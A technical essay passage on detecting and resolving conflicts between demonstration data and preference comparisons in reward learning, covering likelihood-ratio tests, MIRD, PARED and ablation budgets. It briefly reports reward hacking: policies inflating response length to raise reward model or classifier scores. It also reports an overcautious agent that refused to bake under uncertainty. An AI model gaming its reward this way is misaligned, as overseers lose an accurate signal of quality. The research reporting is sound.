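When the disagreement is only noise, demonstrators and raters share one reward but make random errors. Separate fits to the two sources then differ by chance, and the difference shrinks as the data grows. In a conflict, the sources imply different rewards, so the fits stay apart however much data there is. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) models this by giving each source its own altered version of the true reward. Its examples include annotators who disagree about how long an answer should be, and safety engineers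 and car users who care about different aspects of driving.

A small change to the three-response example creates a conflict. Six of ten demonstrators still write A, three write B and one writes C, but now C wins eight of its ten comparisons with B. The demonstrations alone imply a B–C gap of $\ln 3 = 1.10$, and the comparisons alone imply $\ln(2/8) = -1.39$. The joint fit adds the counts, giving 5 choices of B, 9 of C and a gap of −0.59. That gap predicts that 36% of people will choose B over C, whether writing or rating. But 75% of the demonstrators who wrote B or C wrote B, and raters preferred B in 20% of their comparisons.

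With ten times as many people choosing in the same proportions, the joint gap is still −0.59. Its 95% confidence interval now runs from −0.93 to −0.24, which excludes both groups' preferences.

### A test for conflict

A likelihood-ratio test measures how much worse the data fits when both groups have to share a reward. Let $\ell_D$ and $\ell_C$ be the best log-likelihoods that the demonstrations and comparisons can reach separately, and $\ell_{\text{joint}}$ the best total with one reward. The statistic is

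$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\ell_D + \ell_C - \ell_{\text{joint}}\big].$$

A's share fits perfectly either way, so only the choices between B and C matter:

- $\ell_D = 3 \ln 0.75 + \ln 0.25 = -2.25$
- $\ell_C = 2 \ln 0.2 + 8 \ln 0.8 = -5.00$
- $\ell_{\text{joint}} = 5 \ln \tfrac{5}{14} + 9 \ln \tfrac{9}{14} = -9.12$

This gives $\Lambda = 3.7$. If the two groups had the same reward, $\Lambda$ would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time in large samples, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold. In the original example, where eight of ten raters preferred B, $\Lambda$ is 0.04.

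The threshold is only approximate with so few people. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives a $p$-value of 0.09 instead of 0.05. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would be conclusive, because $\Lambda$ would be 37, which chance would produce about once in a billion tries.

A large $\Lambda$ doesn't always mean the groups have different goals. If demonstrators favoured B by 3 to 1 and raters by 30 to 1, the raters might be more careful, and a lower $\beta_D$ would explain the difference. Gaps with opposite signs are much stronger evidence of conflict.

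The threshold also assumes that fitting the sources separately adds exactly one free parameter, which is true here but not for a neural network with billions of parameters. A team with such a reward model could give each source a small correction and check whether this improves the likelihood of held-out data. It could also fit each source with a few interpretable features, such as length and whether the response refuses, and look for features whose weights have opposite signs across sources.

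Agreement within each group shows how much disagreement to expect from noise. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark in which experts compare unlabelled work by people and models, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If all their disagreements came from independent mistakes, each expert would pick the better work about 82% of the time. If demonstrators and raters judge the same pairs and agree much less often across groups than within them, the two groups probably want different things.

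Having the demonstrators rate responses also helps to find the cause of the conflict. If they agree with the raters, they can't or don't produce what they prefer. If they still favour their own kind of response, the two groups have different tastes.

### People who don't demonstrate what they want

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had the same people demonstrate driving and then rate it. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator and returned later as passengers in simulated autonomous cars. On four driving tasks, they rated an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's style and, without knowing it, their own. The team had changed the scenery and smoothed out jitter from the simulator's controls so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving.

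Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own ($p = 0.012$), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. On each task, at least 80% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. Basu and colleagues conclude that people can demonstrate how they drive but perhaps not how they want a car to drive them.

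The evidence is modest. The test counts each student several times, so the $p$-value probably overstates the certainty. The students could choose only among four styles, and the difference was significant on just two of the four tasks. On one of the other two, they chose a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

The same problem may affect other kinds of demonstration. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites evidence that people consistently take too much or too little risk, depending on what they stand to gain or lose. These errors are systematic, so averaging over more demonstrations doesn't remove them.

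### Different people, different standards

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) shows how much can depend on who rates. Several language models and writers from leading creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The raters were 516 college-educated general readers and 28 readers with the same training as the writers. Those 28 included the writers, who never judged their own work.

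When the AI text came from prompted models, the trained readers chose it for writing quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. With $\beta = 1$, the human text's reward is 1.0 units higher than the AI text's based on the trained readers' choices, and 0.3 units lower based on the general readers'. Human passages used as demonstrations would therefore conflict with the trained readers' preferences but not with the general readers'. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI text in 58% of pairs and the general readers in 70%.

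The general readers barely agreed with one another about quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the trained readers scored 0.41. The general readers still clearly preferred the AI on average. Raters who disagree with one another can, as a group, conflict with the demonstrators, so low agreement among raters is not a reason to dismiss the difference as noise.

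Raters may also apply a standard that isn't in the instructions, as the Atari contractors did when they marked down deaths in *Montezuma's Revenge* that didn't lower the score.

Automated raters have their own biases. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), a policy trained on a general-purpose reward model earned more reward mainly by writing longer answers. Human evaluators found these answers verbose and ranked the policy second to last. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. A reward model used as the rater may therefore put demonstrations from another model family at a slight disadvantage.

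### When the model writes better than its demonstrators

Raters now often prefer a language model's output to what a skilled person writes. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote answers to health questions. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above the physician-written ones on every criterion. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but experts are less swayed by style than general readers are.

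Other comparisons are closer. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) trained a model on preferences to answer customer reviews. In one set of comparisons with managers' own replies, the model's replies won 50.0%, tied 11.3% and lost 38.7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that scientists judged GPT-5.2's peer reviews to be at least as good as the best human reviewer's on nearly half of 82 papers.

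These results are a problem for demonstration contrasts, which label the demonstration as better than the policy's response in every pair. If raters would prefer the policy's response in 60% of the pairs, 60% of the labels contradict the raters. A team can check for this conflict cheaply by asking raters to judge a few hundred of the pairs before training on the rest.

Developers increasingly have other models write the demonstrations. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the fine-tuning data for K2-Horizon, a family of open models released in November 2026, came mainly from two other language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. A strong model makes fewer mistakes than a hurried contractor, but its demonstrations can still conflict with preference data.

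In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 safety-related prompts. In one version, the preferred response came from GPT-4o and the rejected one from the model being trained, much as a demonstration might be preferred to the model's own output. In another, the model wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The source of the pairs made little difference to results on general knowledge and reasoning tests. But models trained only on their own responses were the hardest to trick into answering harmful requests, and those trained to prefer a stronger model's responses were the easiest.

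With GPT-4o's responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could tell the two sides apart. The team concludes that the models learned GPT-4o's style instead of what made its answers safe. Each attack rate comes from only 100 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, but the pattern held across the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

A weak demonstrator causes a different conflict. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained a model on pairs in which both responses came from weaker models. SFT on the preferred responses made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs made it better. SFT treats each preferred response as a good choice from all possible responses, but it was only better than its alternative.

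### Why a lower β doesn't resolve a conflict

A team that distrusts its demonstrators may want to lower $\beta_D$, but doing so assumes that the demonstrators want what the raters want but often fail to produce it. Suppose the raters are right and C is better than B by 1.39. A demonstrator with $\beta_D = 1$ who chooses between them should write B 20% of the time. Lowering $\beta_D$ to 0.1 raises the prediction to 47%, and at zero it reaches 50%. The prediction can't go higher, because in the Boltzmann model people never choose a worse option more often than a better one.

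The demonstrators wrote B 75% of the time. With four demonstrators that could be chance, but if 40 each chose by coin toss, 30 or more would choose B only about once in 900 trials. Setting $\beta_D$ low therefore means modeling a consistent preference as random error.

As in the original example, it also inflates the reward for A, which no rater saw. At $\beta_D = 0.1$, A's lead over C grows from 0.85 to 10.3.

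A Boltzmann model can fit demonstrations well and still lead to the wrong goal. Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely short-sighted demonstrators whose behaviour closely matched the model, with nearly the same $\beta$ for every reward. A learner using this model still inferred worse rewards than one that accounted for the bias, because many different rewards were equally consistent with the behaviour.

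### Choosing a response

The table shows what the main responses assume, and their effect on the small example.

| Response | Assumption | B–C gap | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the data as it is | Both groups want the same thing and are equally reliable | −0.59 | 0.85 |
| Lower $\beta_D$ to 0.1 | Both want the same thing, but demonstrators choose almost at random | −1.32 | 10.3 |
| Lower $w$ to 0.1 | Raters are right wherever the two disagree | −1.26 | 0.66 |
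| Use demonstrations only to decide between A and the rest | The team knows what each group is reliable about | −1.39 | 0.63 |
| Learn a reward for each group | Somebody can decide whose reward to pursue | 1.10 or −1.39 | 1.79 or unknown |
| Stay uncertain | The learner can act cautiously or ask | −1.39 to 1.10 | varies |

Reweighting is the easiest option, and it avoids the inflated reward for A. It makes sense if the team knows which group to believe, as it might with Basu and colleagues' passengers. If a source is right about some things and wrong about others, reweighting can't separate the two, because $w$ applies to all of that source's data.

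#### A reward for each source

A team can model each group's reward as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that group. The data determines only the sum, so many different splits fit it equally well. Penalizing the specific parts makes the problem solvable, but it also pushes the shared part towards another compromise between the groups. The split is useful when the team can say what belongs in the specific part, such as a demonstrator's habit of writing long answers.

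*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the compromise by training a separate reward model for each of several conflicting teachers. It then trains a set of policies, each with a different balance between the teachers. The people affected must choose among them, because the method does not learn the right balance from feedback. On four simulated control tasks, the policies came closer than the baselines to the results of training on the true rewards. The teachers were simulated and gave only comparisons, but the same design could train a separate reward model for demonstrators.

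#### Trusting a source on some features

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, keep the parts of a demonstration that the person seems to have paid attention to. For instance, someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee might steer carefully around a laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. The robot uses the variation in the demonstrations to identify which features the person controlled well. It discards what it learned about the neglected features and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then asks comparison questions that focus on the neglected features and tells the person which ones to look at.

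In simulations with ten demonstrations, when the robot could ask only a few questions, this approach outperformed DemPref, which starts from everything in the demonstrations, by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the corrected starting belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward.

The method handles inattention better than conflicting goals. If a driver always follows too closely, the following distance varies little, so the robot would probably classify it as something the driver had taught well. Comparisons on a sample of the trusted features would help catch such habits.

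### Staying uncertain

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, ask what an agent should believe when two learned rewards conflict and it can't tell which is wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Multiplying the likelihoods works badly because every candidate reward makes the data from at least one source very improbable. After normalisation, the agent can assign high probability to a reward that neither source supports, such as the gap of −0.59.

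Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), returns a whole distribution of rewards. It draws each one as follows:

1. Pick a random share $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories in which, on average, a fraction $b$ come from pursuing one input reward and the rest from pursuing the other.
3. Run IRL on the mixture to find a single reward that reproduces its average behaviour.

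If B and C were the only responses, the policy for the demonstrators' reward would write B 75% of the time and the policy for the raters' reward 20%. MIRD would therefore return rewards whose policies write B between 20% and 75% of the time. With the paper's settings, $b$ is below 0.25 or above 0.75 in two thirds of the draws, so most rewards stay fairly close to one group's view.

#### Mixing behaviours instead of rewards

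MIRD mixes behaviours because the average of two rewards can favour something that neither source would choose. Suppose, to make the paper's abstract example concrete, that one source cares only about speed and the other only about comfort, and that the fastest and the most comfortable routes both happen to be safe. The average reward may favour a third route that is fairly fast, fairly comfortable and dangerous. Every MIRD reward preserves what the two behaviours have in common, which here is safety.

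Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that pursuing any MIRD reward earns at least as much true reward as pursuing the worse of the two inputs. If one input would lead to a true return of 10 and the other to 4, pursuing any MIRD reward earns between 4 and 10. The guarantee assumes a Boltzmann policy with the same rationality that the IRL step used, and it doesn't help if both inputs are bad.

A variant called MIRD-IF can take each feature's weight from either source. This allows for the two sources being wrong about different features, but unlike MIRD, it does not guarantee that behaviour shared by both sources will be preserved.

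#### The cooking experiments

The team tested seven ways of combining rewards in a small grid world where an agent cooks. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. The planner pursued reward but avoided actions that would reduce its ability to pursue other rewards in the distribution later.

In one test, one source's reward gave 3 points for cake, the other's gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. MIRD made dough, because both rewards led to cake or toast. MIRD-IF kept the flour, because both sources might have overrated their favourite, which would make pasta the best choice. Adding the rewards together led the agent to make cake or toast without waiting to learn more. The right choice between dough and flour depends on how the sources are likely to be wrong, which can't be determined from the rewards alone.

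In another test, toast was worth 1 to one source and cake was worth between 0.01 and 0.7 to the other. An agent optimizing the sum of the two rewards always made toast, so the source with the larger numbers determined the outcome. This matters for learned reward models because their scales are often arbitrary. MIRD and MIRD-IF were best at keeping both options open, although the agent sometimes did nothing because the IRL step had given dough a negative reward.

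Too much uncertainty can also make an agent too cautious. When both inputs favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1, a method that put a normal distribution around their average still gave a 22% chance that cake was bad. Its agent refused to bake, while agents using the other six methods made the cake.

These experiments were much simpler than training a language model. The rewards were linear, the agent knew the rules of its environment, and the researchers wrote most of the input rewards by hand. Each draw needs a full run of IRL, which they say could take too much computation in realistic settings. They also didn't test whether the distribution helps an agent choose good questions, although that is one of its main intended uses.

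A language-model team can use the idea without running MIRD by keeping a separate reward model for each source, letting the policy act where both models score a response highly, and sending the remaining cases to people. In the small example, it is most useful to check whether raters also like A. If they do, the policy can write A, and the disagreement over B and C hardly matters.

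## Testing whether the combination helps a language model

To find out whether combining demonstrations and preference comparisons helps a language model, a team has to train several models that differ only in their data and training schedule. Even if raters prefer a model trained on both sources to the starting model, one source may have produced all of the improvement, or the team might have achieved more by spending the same money on raters alone.

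### The versions to train

The basic test needs four reward models that start from the same checkpoint. One learns from demonstrations only and one from comparisons only. A staged model trains on demonstrations and then on comparisons, and a joint model trains on both throughout, for the same total number of steps. The team then optimises the same starting policy against each reward. If only some of the policies had already gone through SFT on the demonstrations, a better result might come from the SFT instead of the reward.

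The test also needs a control that replaces the demonstrations with extra comparisons of equal cost. More data of any kind tends to help, so a combination can easily beat the same comparisons without demonstrations. Suppose the trained policy beats the starting model 60% of the time with 6,000 comparisons, 66% after the team adds demonstrations, and 67% if it spends the same money on more comparisons instead. The demonstrations helped, but no more than the extra comparisons would have.

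This control can also be too easy to beat. *URPO* (2025) describes how to train one model both to answer and to judge. Doubling the ratio of preference data to reasoning problems raised the model's RewardBench score only from 85.15 to 85.31. When extra comparisons add so little, almost any other data seems useful by comparison, so the test should cover several data sizes and ratios.

The test needs demonstrations other than the winning responses from the comparisons. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, ran SFT on preferred responses and then DPO on the same pairs. That suits their question of whether a small model can replace human raters, but it adds no second source of data. AIHF's Pythia experiments have the same limitation. Reusing prompts can also hurt performance, as Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found in early experiments for *Balancing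 the Budget*, so they kept the prompts for SFT and DPO separate.

The choice of checkpoint can also change the outcome. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with no instruction training, to solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps. Training on comparisons alone worked poorly. Training on demonstrations first, using less than a tenth of the data budget, improved results by 15% to 20%. In one example, before this training, the model answered a word problem with a single wrong number. After training on 10,000 comparisons alone, it repeated one line over and over. After 1,000 demonstrations alone, it set out the steps properly but subtracted where it should have added. With 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it got the answer right.

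An experiment like this mostly measures how well a model learns a format from demonstrations. A better test of what the reward model learns from them about quality would start from a model that already follows instructions and has not been trained on the demonstrations used in the test.

Equal compute is harder to arrange than equal data because joint methods often generate new responses throughout training. The other versions should get the same number of generated responses, and every version should get the same number of tuning runs.

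### An illustrative budget

The table below uses invented prices of $2 per demonstration and $1 per comparison. This ratio is plausible for short answers. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison, and they paid about twice as much for a demonstration by GPT-4o as for a comparison. A long answer by an expert would cost far more.

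| Version (illustrative) | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Data cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 3,000 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Comparisons only | 0 | 6,000 | $6,000 |
| Staged, and joint | 3,000 | 6,000 | $12,000 |
| Control: extra comparisons replace demonstrations | 0 | 12,000 | $12,000 |
| Control: extra demonstrations replace comparisons | 6,000 | 0 | $12,000 |
| Staged, and joint, with fewer demonstrations | 1,500 | 9,000 | $12,000 |
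| Staged, and joint, with more demonstrations | 4,500 | 3,000 | $12,000 |

All the versions can share one pool of 6,000 demonstrations and 12,000 comparisons, which costs $24,000. Two test sets, with 1,000 comparisons each, add another $2,000 in total. For each of the three mixtures, raters then compare the joint policy's responses with those of the staged policy and the two $12,000 controls. At 1,000 judgments per match-up, this adds $9,000. The total is $35,000, excluding compute.

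A match-up of 1,000 judgments would usually detect a true win rate of 55% but usually miss one of 52%. The team should also train each of the ten versions with at least three random seeds, which makes at least 30 policies, and divide the judgments among the seeds. Otherwise, a single lucky run could decide the result.

### What to measure

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is the easiest measure to compute, but a difference of a percentage point or two means little when the labels are noisy. Tao and Li trained a model with only 125 million parameters on some of Anthropic's human comparisons, then used it to label the rest. When the model disagreed with the human label, nearly half of the responses it chose were better by Tao and Li's measure.

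Ranking pairs of responses from a single policy is a harder test, and closer to reinforcement learning, where the reward has to rank the policy's own outputs. The team should draw some of these pairs from the trained policies, because the starting policy may never produce the responses that exploit the reward.

The quality of responses after optimisation matters most. The judge of that quality should be independent of the training reward, so it can't be the reward model and ideally isn't another model from the same developer. Human raters are the best choice, as long as their comparisons weren't used to train the reward. A judge should see each pair of responses in both orders, because some judges favour whichever comes first.

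The team also needs to measure how far each policy drifted from the starting model, usually by taking the average log-ratio from the drift penalty with the starting model as the reference. If the joint policy wins 60% of the time after drifting twice as far as a staged policy that wins 58%, the staged reward may be better, and its policy may only need more training. Saving checkpoints during training lets the team compare win rates at equal drift.

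Finally, after every stage, the team should use more than one measure to test whether the model still retains what it learned from each source. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, for example, the helpfulness margin fell by 69%, but accuracy on helpfulness was still 55.4%, above the neutral baseline. The margin alone would have made the forgetting look almost complete.

### Published ablations

Few studies of language models vary both kinds of data, and none of the four below trained every version in the design above.

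| Study | Versions | Data | Result | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Each source alone, staged | 100 to 20,000 examples in five ratios | Demonstrations alone were best below 1,000 examples, and mixtures were best with more | No joint version or separate reward model |
| Misra and colleagues | Each source alone, joint | 10,000 or 20,000 user edits | Joint training was far better on summaries but level or worse on emails | No staged version, and one dataset supplied both sources |
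| Fernando and colleagues | Staged, joint | Two datasets with three weightings | Joint win rates of 82% to 88%, against 57% to 66% for staged | Neither source alone |
| Zeng and colleagues, AIHF on Mistral 7B | Staged, joint | UltraChat and UltraFeedback | RewardBench accuracy of 72.6%, against 71.2% for staged | No demonstrations-only reward in that table |

Raghavendra and colleagues come closest to testing this, with over 1,000 training runs on four tasks. For each budget, every mixture had the same total number of examples, so the version with only comparisons also serves as a control in which extra comparisons replace the demonstrations. With larger budgets, mixtures with more comparisons than demonstrations usually worked best. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.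 The team also simulated prices for a demonstration ranging from a fifth to ten times the price of a comparison. At most of these prices, it was worth buying some demonstrations first and then mainly comparisons.

This is good evidence that the ratio matters, but weaker evidence that human writers and human raters complement each other. Only the summary task combined human-written demonstrations with separate human comparisons. For helpfulness, the demonstrations were the highest-rated responses from the same datasets that supplied the comparisons, although on different prompts. In mathematics, both responses in each comparison came from a Llama model that had already been trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so even the comparisons-only version depended on demonstrations that weren't counted in its budget.

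*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning on users' edits to a model's drafts. Each edited text is both a demonstration and the winner of a comparison with the original draft. Language models played the users. "Strong" users edited each draft to satisfy all of their hidden preferences, and "weak" users satisfied only some. The table shows how much a strong user later had to change each policy's responses, relative to their length, so lower is better.

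| Training | Summaries, strong-user data | Summaries, weak-user data | Emails, strong-user data | Emails, weak-user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The large gains on summaries can't come from a second source of information, because both losses used the same edits. One plausible explanation is that the SFT term kept DPO from failing. On summaries with data from strong users, DPO alone did worse than no training at all. On emails, where DPO alone worked well, adding the SFT term brought no benefit. The SFT results also depended heavily on the demonstrator, since training on weak users' partial edits barely improved the model's summaries.

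Misra and colleagues also kept the SFT, DPO and joint policies and had an algorithm choose among them based on how much users edited each one's responses. The algorithm's worst shortfall from the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the joint policy. A team with live feedback may therefore not need to choose one method before deployment.

### How far demonstrations go alone

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* helps fill the gap in the AIHF comparison. After two rounds on UltraChat, a reward model trained only on demonstrations ranked 69.8% of RewardBench pairs correctly, close to the 71.2% for a model trained on comparisons and the 72.6% for one trained on both. The demonstration-trained model scored much higher than the comparison-trained model on reasoning (87.9% against 69.2%) but lower on safety (48.9% against 63.7%) and ordinary chat. If these figures are comparable, the two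 sources complement each other, and joint training kept only part of the demonstrations' advantage in reasoning. But the figures come from separate experiments with different training procedures, so they only suggest what a proper ablation might find.

A demonstrations-only version can also contain hidden preference data. In the same paper, a 1-billion-parameter model learned from 10,000 summaries written by a larger model. Its win rate against the larger model rose from 24% after SFT to 33%. The larger model had trained on human comparisons, so its summaries reflected what raters liked.

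A handful of demonstrations may be enough to teach a language model to sound like a particular person. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) introduced DITTO, which trains on comparisons that rank demonstrations above the model's own responses, and responses from later policies above those from earlier ones. The paper tested it with seven writing samples from each of 20 authors, using GPT-4 to judge which text sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its match-ups with other methods, while SFT won 65% of its own. Resemblance is the right measure for this task, but it doesn't show whether readers would like the text.

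#### PARED

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) tests how much demonstrations can improve general response quality. Its method, PARED, uses no human comparisons, and in the main experiments GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations instead of humans.

PARED describes each response with eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from the language model Gemma 3 27B, the shares of five topics, and the length. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. PARED keeps retraining the classifier on new responses as the policy changes.

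The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, with separate demonstrations for adults and children. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each policy with the original model on 400 new prompts per audience. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
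| SFT, then DPO on demonstration contrasts | 82.0% | – |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

PARED added almost seven points to the score of a model already trained with SFT on the same 4,000 demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations, PARED beat SFT by about as much, and running SFT before PARED made little difference. SFT had therefore not used all the useful information in the demonstrations, as the earlier work on learning rewards from SFT data also found.

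PARED's lead over DPO is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the table compares both policies with the original model, not with each other. Extra compute may also explain some of the difference, since PARED trained for 1,250 steps on fresh responses, while DPO trained for 250 on stored pairs.

Gemma's ratings are themselves judgments of quality, so the demonstrations weren't the only source of information about it. Reinforcement learning on the average of the two ratings, with no demonstrations, won 72.4% of the time, the same as PARED without SFT. After SFT, training on the ratings lowered the win rate to 73.8%, while PARED raised it. In that case, the reward seems to have learned from the demonstrations how to weigh the features. But with Gemma 3 4B as the policy, training on the ratings after SFT won 75.9% of the time and PARED only 61.8%. Gemma and Gemini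 both come from Google, so the judge may also favor some of the same qualities as the rater.

#### Good separation, modest selection

A separate PARED experiment shows that a classifier can be good at telling demonstrations from a model's responses but much worse at choosing among those responses. A classifier trained to distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from responses by the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored a random demonstration above a random response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. The team then used it to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses to each prompt. Its pick beat another randomly chosen candidate only 58.2% of the time. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which is consistent with no benefit.

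Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. The classifier may also have relied on differences between the two models' writing. When GPT-5.1 wrote both the demonstrations and the ordinary responses, the classifier scored the demonstration higher only 68% of the time.

The training reward would have been an even worse measure of response quality. In one run after SFT, the team stopped updating the classifier, and the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the classifier scored the policy's responses above the demonstrations in about 92% of pairs, but Gemini preferred them to the original model's responses only 58.1% of the time. With regular updates, the average length stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%.
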